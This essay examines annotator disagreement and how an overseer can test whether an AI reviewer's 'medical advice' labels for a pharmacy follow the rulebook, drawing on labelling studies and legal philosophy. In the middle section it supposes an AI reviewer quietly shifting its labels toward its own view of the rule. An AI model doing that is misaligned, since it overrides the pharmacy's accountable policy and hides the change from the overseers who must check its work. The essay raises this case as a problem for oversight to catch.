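Plank treats errors as a separate matter and gives lapses of attention as an example. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines errors more broadly as labels that people give for invalid reasons, including a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. An overseer can't tell from either definition which reasons are valid. Plank acknowledges this gap and calls for more theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case. In a prescriptive task, the rulebook can settle much of this question, because a reason it excludes is invalid for that task, even if it would be sensible elsewhere.

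Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. Under the weak form, developers gather many labels or hold a discussion in which everyone can speak, then settle on one label per example. Under the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. If seven people in ten call a reply medical advice, a weak perspectivist might record "medical advice". A strong perspectivist would keep all ten labels, perhaps by putting the reply into the training data ten times, once with each label.

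They recommend the approach for medicine as well as for matters of taste. In one of their studies, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. A patient usually either has the condition or does not, so some of the readings were presumably wrong, but keeping all 13 readings is useful as a record of how uncertain the diagnosis was.

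The strong form suits a descriptive task well. In a prescriptive task, it would preserve misapplications of the rule alongside correct labels, so the pharmacy would benefit more from the weak form, in which several readers help work out what the rulebook requires. Xu and colleagues go further than either form, arguing that developers should preserve human variation for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve a model's performance. They accept that some settings need a single decision, and suggest recording the dissent next to it, as courts do.

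### Careless and prejudiced labels

The main objection to perspectivism is that annotators can excuse any bad label as a minority perspective, even if they clicked at random or dislike the people in the examples.

Carelessness is common enough for this to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. It also notes that some annotators produce low-quality labels to earn more. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, think it will have limited use unless its supporters find ways to maintain data quality without discarding disagreement.

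They reply that developers have been using the wrong filter, because removing annotators who often differ from the majority removes thoughtful dissenters as well as careless people. Developers can instead check whether annotators give the same label when they see an example again, include some examples on which nobody could reasonably disagree, and require a few rounds of practice. A thoughtful dissenter can pass all of these checks, but someone clicking at random will probably fail. Researchers have also asked annotators to explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations are sound, as in the VariErr dataset.

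This is a good answer to carelessness, but a prejudiced annotator can be attentive and consistent. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that targeted instructions reduce racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. Going back to majority voting would not help where the majority holds the prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community under discussion and understand the example better than anyone else, in which case the average itself may be prejudiced.

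They propose that whoever designs the task should state the limits of acceptable disagreement beforehand. For example, a painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled a "painting" or a "bird", but not a "cat". This seems right, though it concedes something to the objection. Excluding a sincere and consistent opinion because it is prejudiced requires a rule, and to that extent the task becomes prescriptive. A survey can accurately show that a third of its respondents find a dialect offensive, but that result doesn't settle whether a moderation system should act on their opinion, which is a policy decision.

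### How much ordinary concepts differ

Perspectivism matters more if people's concepts differ widely, and not only over slurs and politics. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested whether they do, using ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 participants received one target, such as a finch, and answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for 36 pairs. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

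The researchers then estimated how many versions of each concept their participants had, using a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. The method adds a group only when doing so explains the answers sufficiently better, after allowing for how inconsistently people answered repeated questions. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns exist in the population as a whole. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

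These results are weaker evidence about boundaries than they may seem, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches. Someone who follows Burge would probably say the groups understand one shared concept differently. The study does show that people attach stable and measurably different ideas to the same everyday word, so differences near a boundary are unsurprising.

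On every question, participants also guessed how many people in 100 would give the same answer as they did. They guessed about two-thirds, almost regardless of the actual level of agreement, until it rose above roughly 80%. Even those whose answer hardly anyone shared tended to think most people agreed with them. An overseer's feeling that anyone would call a reply medical advice is therefore poor evidence that other people would. Asking five colleagues separately is a quick way to check.

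### What the preference figures show

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Xu and colleagues report that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases are "pure annotation error". If that were true, an overseer could assume that about three in four disputes are legitimate. Both figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), but only one is correct.

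Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured different replies, unless every annotator called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged, or about 31% overall. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better than the other.

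The other figure has weaker support. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to them, often several to one pair. Reply length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. They conclude that factors of this kind influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The "fewer than 25%" is probably the remainder, which need not consist of annotators' mistakes. An annotator who prefers short replies may also have misread one of the replies. The researchers do list "errors" as a cause, at 14% and 24%, but these are errors in the chatbots' replies that annotators had missed or weighed differently.

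The study has no category for annotators' own mistakes, so it did not measure how common they are. It does provide good evidence that many people who disagree about replies have sensible reasons, so it is unsafe to treat every minority label as a mistake. However, an overseer cannot use these figures to decide any particular dispute.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs. It picked a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%), so the fact that it picked a winner was not evidence that a right answer existed.

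### Whose view an AI's label expresses

The differences discussed so far are between people. If an AI reviewer draws a concept's boundary differently, that might be another perspective that a perspectivist should preserve, or the reviewer might be a tool that has gone out of calibration.

One reason to treat the AI reviewer as an instrument is that the pharmacy chose the policy, answers to customers for it and can change it. If the reviewer substitutes its own boundary, nobody accountable has decided what customers may read. The usual reasons for preserving a person's dissent also apply less well to an AI. A person's label may represent part of a population, come from someone the decision affects, or rest on experience the other annotators lack. The AI reviewer is not a customer who might take the ibuprofen. A thousand labels from copies of one model are also much less independent than labels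 from a thousand people, because the copies share their training and will tend to share its faults. Gruber and colleagues identify bias and lack of accountability as the open problems with using language models as annotators.

People sometimes want the AI's own view. A pharmacist drafting a new rule might show the AI fifty replies, with no definition, and ask which it would call medical advice. This is a descriptive task, with the AI as the respondent. Its answers can be inconsistent, but they are not mistaken merely because the pharmacist would have drawn the line somewhere else. Gruber and colleagues argue that when labels vary for good reasons, it matters who provides them, including whether the labeler is a person or a particular model. An AI's dissent can also be useful in a prescriptive task. Pharmacists who share a habit may never notice that their rule doesn't cover packet doses,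 and a reviewer without the habit may expose the gap. The overseer should then examine the AI's reading as an argument about the rule rather than count it as a vote.

A study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments shows how hard it can be to separate concept errors from defensible differences. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the dialect labelled each one. Judged by the majority labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender as sexist, including religious advice on modesty. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced the overflagging but did not end it. The improvement suggests that part of the gap came from using a different standard. The rest could be misapplication, or a reading that the definition permits. Bazaid and Zubiaga also point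 out that scoring by majority marks a model wrong whenever it agrees with the one annotator in three who dissented, so an annotator may have shared some of the model's remaining judgments. But if a moderation team wants to know how Moroccan speakers judge a comment, the model's own opinion of modesty is irrelevant, and its answers should be compared with the Moroccan speakers' labels.

Predicting what people would say is therefore a separate task, and the predictions can be checked against what people actually say. Xu and Jurgens describe models that predict each annotator's label, or the spread of labels in a population. They also warn that group membership does not reliably predict an individual's labels, so telling an AI to answer "as an elderly patient" is a poor substitute for asking elderly patients.

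Many rule-givers also tell the AI to use its judgement where their rules give no answer. Its view then carries weight within the limits they set, but they can narrow those limits or take the decision back.

The instrument view is the sounder default for an AI reviewer whose labels decide what customers see. The AI's view counts as a perspective when someone has asked for it as one, and the record should then show that it came from an AI. A reviewer that thinks the pharmacy's rule is bad should be able to say so in a comment while still labelling by the rule. If it shifts its labels towards its own view without saying so, the overseer won't be able to tell this from a concept error.

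The table shows whose judgment is final in each kind of task. It draws on Fleisig and colleagues' suggestion that labelling tasks range from "democratic", where everyone's view counts, to "expert-driven".

| Task | Standard for a label | Who holds authority over the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a policy, such as the pharmacy's rule on medical advice | The rulebook in force | The body that issued the rulebook |
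| Judging a specialist fact, such as whether a drug is safe with kidney disease | The best available evidence | Qualified experts |
| Surveying opinions | The respondent's own considered view | Each respondent, for their own label |
| Setting a community's norms | The members' views, within stated limits | The community or its representatives |
| Predicting how people would label something | The labels those people actually give | The people whose labels the AI predicts |
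| Using delegated judgement | The limits in the rulebook and, inside them, the AI's consistent judgement | The body that delegated the judgement |
| Giving the AI's own opinion on request | The AI's consistent judgement | The AI, for the opinion; whoever asked, for what to do with it |

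## Testing whether the AI stands by its own use of the concept

The pharmacy's reviewer still flags the ibuprofen reply after seeing the full conversation and being told to apply the pharmacy's policy. If it has drawn the boundary of "medical advice" in an unusual but defensible place, it should draw it in the same place each time. A reviewer that flags one reply giving a dose printed on the packet and passes the next is not applying a consistent boundary. The overseer can check this without knowing the correct label, by comparing the reviewer's answers with one another.

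### Why a correct definition proves little

The overseer might ask the reviewer to define medical advice. Teachers test students in a similar way, since someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference is reasonable for people but risky for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts with the set X of all texts that bear on a concept, such as every poem that someone might call a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*. The set of interpretations that people might hold, F_h, is small because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that the middle line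 of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

A keystone is a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding. Formally, if f belongs to F_h and f matches f* on every question in the keystone, then f = f*. Suppose people held only three interpretations of "haiku": three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, and any three-line poem. The question "How many syllables must the middle line have?" would separate all three, so it would be a keystone on its own.

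A language model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It might correctly say that the middle line of a haiku has seven syllables, then accept any short poem about autumn leaves as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. The model's interpretation, f, matches the correct one, f*, on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Passing the keystone is therefore good evidence that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

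The framework allows only one correct interpretation per concept, so it counts every defensible alternative as a misunderstanding. This does little harm with haikus, but it works poorly for a rulebook that contains only the words "medical advice".

To measure how often models fail in this way, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and seven models gave one 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to generate an example under constraints (such as including a particular word), and to edit an example to fit or not fit the concept. The potemkin rate, which measures how often the models then failed, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

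These rates are on different scales. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no classification is right half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples, but failed at about 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline, and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a fair criticism of the claim that no human would answer as the models did. The post also halves all three rates to undo the doubling, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. An overseer doesn't need the comparison with people, because the study shows that a model with a good definition can still produce many bad labels. A slightly longer test doesn't solve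 the problem. When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its performance on ten further questions improved only modestly.

### Producing an example and then judging it

A model that misclassifies examples might have one stable interpretation that differs from f*, or it might have several that conflict. Mancoridis and colleagues separate these possibilities with an incoherence test:

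1. Ask the model to write an example of a concept or, in half the trials, something that is not an example.
2. In a fresh query, show the model the text and ask whether it is an example of the concept.
3. Count a mismatch if the answer contradicts what the model set out to write.

Non-examples are necessary because a model that labeled every text an example would otherwise get a perfect score. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples for each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 2,880 texts. The researchers again doubled the share of mismatches, so that 0 means none and 1 means as many as guessing would produce.

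Suppose a model always takes "haiku" to mean a poem with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. It will write such a poem and later accept it, so the test records no mismatch, although an expert would reject the poem. A model that writes by 5-8-5 but judges by 5-7-5 will reject its own poem. The test doesn't compare the model's answers with f*, so a low score is compatible with a correct concept, a defensible alternative or a stable mistake. A high score suggests that the model isn't using a single concept.

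The table also includes the results of a related test, in which the model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its answers in a fresh query. Some of the answers contained an error the model had inserted on request. Chance level is 1 on this scale too.

| Model | Incoherence score | Share of texts mismatched | Failure to grade its own answers as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
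| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.03 | about 2% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.09 | about 5% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | about 7% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL (Alibaba) | 0.13 | about 7% | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 0.19 | about 10% | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.61 | about 31% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 |
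| Overall | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 |

Most of the models usually agreed with themselves about whether a text was an example. But models that did well on one consistency test did not necessarily do well on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst incoherence scores and the best score for grading its own answers, while o3-mini was the most coherent model and did much worse at grading. The LessWrong post notes the same puzzle for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. An overseer should therefore test the kind of judgment the reviewer will have to make rather than rely on a general consistency score.

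The models' classifications departed most from the reference labels in psychology, where the average potemkin rate was about 0.69, compared with 0.42 in game theory. Yet their incoherence scores were lowest in psychology, at 0.12, and highest in game theory, at 0.31. The psychology labels came from the majority vote of three psychologists, who judged whether Reddit posts showed biases such as catastrophizing. The models may have applied these concepts consistently but drawn the boundaries differently from the panel. However, the incoherence test used examples the models wrote themselves. A model asked for an example of catastrophizing will probably write an obvious one, which is easy to recognise later, while a real post may be a borderline case. An overseer should therefore ask for examples close to the boundary.

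A mismatch can arise because the model failed to write what it intended, even if its concept is consistent. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises the mistake. It could have one sound concept that it applied badly. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them. If so, even a model with one stable concept may reject many of its own attempts at hard tasks. This matters less in the pharmacy example, since a short reply containing medical advice is easy to write.

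### What newer models do

All of these models are now old. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the approach to twelve tests, 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produces something and then judges it. The paper reports agreement on the same kind of scale as kappa, so a higher score is better here.

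In the tests closest to the original, the AI has to give a valid or an invalid example of a concept. Average agreement was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. On the 2025 scale, these would be incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.22, the same as before. The match is partly a coincidence, since the concepts and prompts differed, but the results don't suggest that the problem had gone away.

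Scores for individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, which means it contradicted itself on invalid examples more often than random answers would have. GPT-5.2 scored somewhat lower than GPT-5 on both, but each figure comes from so few trials that chance could explain the gap. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in 2025 but was close to perfect on several of the 2026 tests.

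In another test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then solves it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13. Success on ordinary questions from the same sources did not explain such differences. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these ten. Scores vary so much between models and between tests that the pharmacy cannot infer its reviewer's consistency from an older model's results, even if the same company made both.

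### Four annotators reread their own labels

The incoherence test uses examples that the model invents, but an overseer with a disputed label needs to know whether the labeler would still give that label on reflection. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a way to check this with human annotators, in order to separate mistakes from human label variation.

The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers took 500 items that earlier annotators had labeled differently. In the first round, four annotators with training in computational linguistics gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.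 The researchers set aside a further 331 "I don't know" answers.

At least a month later, each annotator saw every item's labels and explanations, including their own, with no names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The four annotators made 7,732 judgments on 1,933 explanations. An explanation is self-validated if the annotator who wrote it accepts it, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three do.

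Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. Under this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the items (about 15%) were errors.

One item has the premise that low marginal costs might bring a newspaper's price for preprints down to 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave three different labels:

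| Label | Explanation, in brief | Its author's later verdict | Verdicts of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (annotator 4) | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejects | All reject |
| Neutral (annotator 1) | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Accepts | All accept |
| Neutral (annotator 3) | The text gives no maximum | Accepts | All accept |
| Contradiction (annotator 2) | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects | Two accept, one rejects |

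Entailment is an error by any of these standards. Contradiction is an error under self-validation, but it passes peer validation because two of the three other annotators found the explanation sensible. Annotator 2 seems right to have withdrawn it, since a statement about how low a price may go sets no upper limit. But if annotator 2 had defended the explanation instead of reconsidering, self-validation would have counted contradiction as legitimate variation.

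Across all the items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 before validation. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only self-validated labels, and to 0.69 when they kept only peer-validated ones. This version of alpha gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap. Part of the rise comes from the method itself, because peer validation removes the labels that other annotators reject, so the remaining labels will tend to agree better even when the peers are mistaken. Items still had 1.5 labels each on average after self-validation, down from about 1.8, which is better evidence that the method preserves variation.

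### Whose second look should count

Self-validation protects an annotator with an unusual but settled view, because other annotators cannot outvote them. It also catches slips, but it depends on how willing people are to admit a mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr judgments and found that the four annotators varied greatly in their willingness to withdraw their own labels. The item made almost no difference to how often people withdrew a label. The odds of withdrawing one were also about a third lower on ambiguous items, even though annotators departed from the consensus most often on these. Chew and colleagues suggest that people saw their own reading of an ambiguous item as coherent even when others disagreed. It may also be that almost any explanation looks acceptable when the text is vague. If so, self-validation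 is weakest on the borderline cases that an overseer most needs to resolve.

Peer validation catches mistakes that an author cannot see. Peers alone rejected 60% of the explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one kind of validation. But peers apply their own standards. In the reanalysis, whether an explanation passed depended far more on who judged it than on who wrote it, and certain pairs of annotators were especially likely or unlikely to accept each other's reasons. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree reliably because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

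The two methods overlap, but neither can replace the other. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used peers' verdicts to list the 100 most suspect labels. The people who assigned them had withdrawn 47, compared with about 15 in a random list. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found 46 withdrawn labels when it scored the same explanations.

Which verdict counts for more should depend on what the labels are for. In a survey of opinions, the respondent's own second look should settle the matter. In a task that applies a policy, people who know the rulebook should also judge the explanation. Their rejection isn't final either, but the overseer can use it to work out which part of the rule to read.

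*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErr's labels and explanations to model how each annotator reasons, without trying to find errors. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) separated errors from variation in a different way in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*. They reviewed 300 labels for how one sentence relates to the next, and judged for themselves why each label differed from the others. They attributed 31% of the labels to real ambiguity and 11% to error, and found that ambiguity can make the two hard to tell apart.

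Yung and colleagues also noticed that two annotators often chose "no relation" when a case was difficult. They were using the label to avoid deciding, but in a count of labels this looked like a consistent preference. An AI reviewer might flag a reply as medical advice for the same reason, so it needs a "not sure" option before anyone treats its flags as evidence of where it draws the boundary.

### Five steps for an AI reviewer's labels

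An overseer can combine the two methods. The procedure below starts from one disputed reply and takes an AI reviewer a few minutes.

The overseer submits the same file five times, each time in a fresh session. The VariErr annotators waited a month, which gave them time to forget their earlier answers, but the model doesn't need a wait because a fresh session contains nothing from the earlier ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of a test's runs gave that test's most common result. If one label differs from the other four, the overseer therefore has no reason to suspect more than a slip.

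**Reword.** Next, the overseer changes details that shouldn't matter, replacing the ibuprofen with paracetamol and its own packet dose, writing "2 tablets" as "two tablets", and reordering the customer's sentences. The overseer keeps the question to the reviewer the same, because a different question can shift the labels by itself, as it did in the study of clothing and school meal rules. The overseer then changes something that should matter, such as replacing the dose with the price of a box of sixteen tablets. If the reviewer flags the price too, its boundary isn't "tells a person how much of a drug to take". The overseer can also run the incoherence test here by asking the reviewer to write five replies it would only just flag and five it would only just pass, then submitting them later as new cases.

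The reviewer gives a one-sentence reason with each label, because a reason written afterwards may have little to do with how it chose the label. The overseer asks only about the label the reviewer gave. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four open models to explain the possible labels for the VariErr items and to skip any they could not justify. The models gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, whereas the human annotators had explained fewer than two.

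To test the reviewer's reason, the overseer lists it in a fresh session among reasons for the opposite label, unsigned and in random order, and asks whether each one supports its label. Zuo and colleagues found that four models judged their own explanations more critically when they saw all of their explanations for an item together than when they scored them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.65 out of 1. The study did not have the models judge one another's explanations, so it is unclear how much a second model's verdict would add. The list should include one plainly bad reason, such as "the reply is medical advice because it is polite", because a model may accept whatever it reads or give way to any objection. If it accepts the bad reason, its verdicts are worth little.

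Finally, the reviewer labels the original file again with the reasons in view, then labels several similar replies without seeing the reasons. If it has really changed where it draws the boundary, its labels on the similar replies should change too.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes between identical runs | A slip, or a case the reviewer can't decide | Correct the label and leave the rule alone |
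| The label changes with the drug's name or other irrelevant details | The label depends on a cue outside the concept | Find the cue and check other replies that contain it |
| The reviewer rejects its own reason after reading the others | An error, by VariErr's standard | Correct the label and test similar replies |
| The reviewer accepts the plainly bad reason too | Its verdicts on reasons carry no information | Rely on the repeated and reworded cases |
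| The label and reason survive every step | A settled boundary | Compare the boundary with the rulebook |

The overseer's own label should go through the same steps where possible. A person cannot start a fresh session, but a colleague can slip the reply back into the overseer's queue a few weeks later. If the overseer then flags the packet dose, the dispute may disappear.

For peer validation, the pharmacy needs judges who do not share the reviewer's habits. Copies of the same model are a poor choice, and different models may not be independent enough either, since Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes. The overseer would probably learn more from two pharmacists who know the rulebook than from ten more models.

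Self-validation can also remove labels that other people would defend. Zuo and colleagues trained small models on the VariErr labels and compared their predictions with the answers of 100 other people. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn brought the predictions no closer to those answers. The overseer should therefore record each withdrawn label and the reason given for it, in case another reviewer gives the same reason and stands by it.

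### Consistent and wrong

An AI's use of a concept must be consistent to be a defensible alternative, but a concept error can be just as consistent. For example, someone who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write poems that way, recognise such poems as haikus and defend the pattern for years.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found evidence of this in medicine. They took physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on realistic clinical cases and measured how often each of ten models repeated them. They compared this rate with each model's self-consistency on the same medical concepts. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. They estimated that the odds of repeating a mistake were about three times as high for a perfectly consistent model as for one whose consistency was at chance level.

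This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared the ten models with each other. Within any one model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not noticeably more prone to error. The pattern also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, which measures whether a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then endorses it. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning will score well on that test, and may also leave safety warnings out of its clinical advice. Some of the measured consistency may therefore have been leniency toward incomplete reasoning.

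Even so, the study doesn't justify treating a consistent reviewer as a correct one. A reviewer that flags every reply containing a drug's name and a number can pass all five steps. On every run, it will flag a reply stating the price of a box of sixteen tablets, give the same reason, and stand by that reason after reading the pharmacists' objections. An overseer can show that this is an error only by checking the rulebook, under which the price is not medical advice.

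## Judging whether the rule allows the AI's reading

An AI reviewer that labels consistently and stands by its reasons may still be applying the wrong concept, so the overseer now has to compare its reading with the rulebook. To find out whether the AI made an error, the overseer needs to ask whether a careful reader of this rulebook could have arrived at the AI's reading, not which reading is better. Appeal judges do something similar, because they often review decisions they would not have made themselves and may reverse one only when the law allows it.

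### A settled core and a doubtful fringe

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases, surrounded by a fringe of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies.

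Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, summarises why Hart thought that nobody could write a rule without a fringe of unclear cases. People who make rules don't know all the situations that will arise, and they haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. A judge who faces such a case has to make what Hart called "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

When the pharmacy banned medical advice, it may have been thinking of customers who change their own prescriptions, without considering photos of ibuprofen packets. If so, it has no view about packet doses for the overseer to discover. On Hart's account, a reviewer makes a mistake if it passes a reply telling a customer to double their blood-pressure tablets, but flagging the packet dose is a choice the rule left open.

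Hart also observed that most uses of a rule fall in its core, and that the cases people take to court come mostly from the fringe. Likewise, an overseer's disputed labels can be almost all borderline cases even if the rule is clear for 99 replies in 100, so they are poor evidence of how vague the rule is overall.

### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a typical vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that the word "vehicle" does not determine the core cases by itself. We find those cases easy because we already have some idea of what the rule is for.

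In another of Fuller's examples, a rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would really be unfaithful to the law.

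The pharmacy could easily write a rule with the same defect. Suppose its rulebook defines medical advice as a recommendation fitted to a particular customer's condition. A customer writes that they have swallowed a whole box of ibuprofen and feel faint, and the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance. This reply fits the definition, so a reviewer that flags it has followed the rule, though hardly anyone at the pharmacy would want the reply blocked. Unless the rulebook includes an instruction to put purpose above wording, the definition is at fault, and retraining the reviewer would be the wrong remedy.

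A rule's purpose is also easier to invent than its wording. One manager may think the pharmacy banned medical advice to protect customers, and another that it wanted to avoid lawsuits. Repeating the dose printed on the packet probably serves the first aim, but a cautious lawyer might prefer a chatbot that never states a dose. An overseer who relies on a purpose should therefore be able to point to where the pharmacy stated it.

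### One concept and several conceptions of it

Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, described another way a rule can leave room for disagreement. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he wouldn't limit the instruction to those, and he would accept that his children might convince him that one of the examples was wrong. He has given them the concept of fairness and left them to work out what it requires. If he had told them what he counts as unfair, he would have given them a conception, or particular account, of fairness, and his own view would have decided what was unfair.

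An overseer can ask whether the rulebook contains a concept or a conception. If it has only the words "medical advice", it contains a concept, and the reviewer's boundary and the overseer's are both conceptions of it. If it defines medical advice, it contains the pharmacy's own conception, so a reviewer that applies a different one has misapplied the rule. An overseer who wrote down only the concept is wrong to later enforce a personal conception as though it had been in the rulebook.

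The comparison with fairness has limits. People argue about what fairness requires, whereas a pharmacy may only want "medical advice" to mean whatever its regulator means by it. If so, the overseer should look up the regulator's definition before treating the two boundaries as rival conceptions.

### How people read such rules

Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, tested whether people side with a rule's wording or its purpose when the two conflict. Their studies had 5,794 participants, and the main survey covered 15 countries. Participants mostly followed the wording, though how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries. Legal experts followed it more than laypeople did, because their moral view of an act had less influence on whether they thought it broke the rule.

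The researchers then had pairs of people play a game in which they earned more if they reached the same verdict, but they could not talk to each other. This made them read the rules more literally. Strangers can coordinate on a rule's wording when they aren't sure they share a view of its purpose. Two reviewers may therefore agree because both read the rule literally, and their agreement isn't evidence that the pharmacy meant it that way.

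A dictionary will not settle how to read the rule either. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia asked judges, law students and laypeople to classify things, including possible vehicles. Some relied on their own understanding of a word, some used a dictionary definition, and others used data on how the word is used in a large collection of texts. Neither the definitions nor the usage data reliably led to the same answers as people's own understanding. People given definitions tended to read words broadly, while those given usage data tended to keep to typical cases. An AI reviewer that supports its flag with a dictionary definition has therefore shown that a broad reading is possible, but not that most people would understand the rule that way.

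### How wrong a decision must be before a court reverses it

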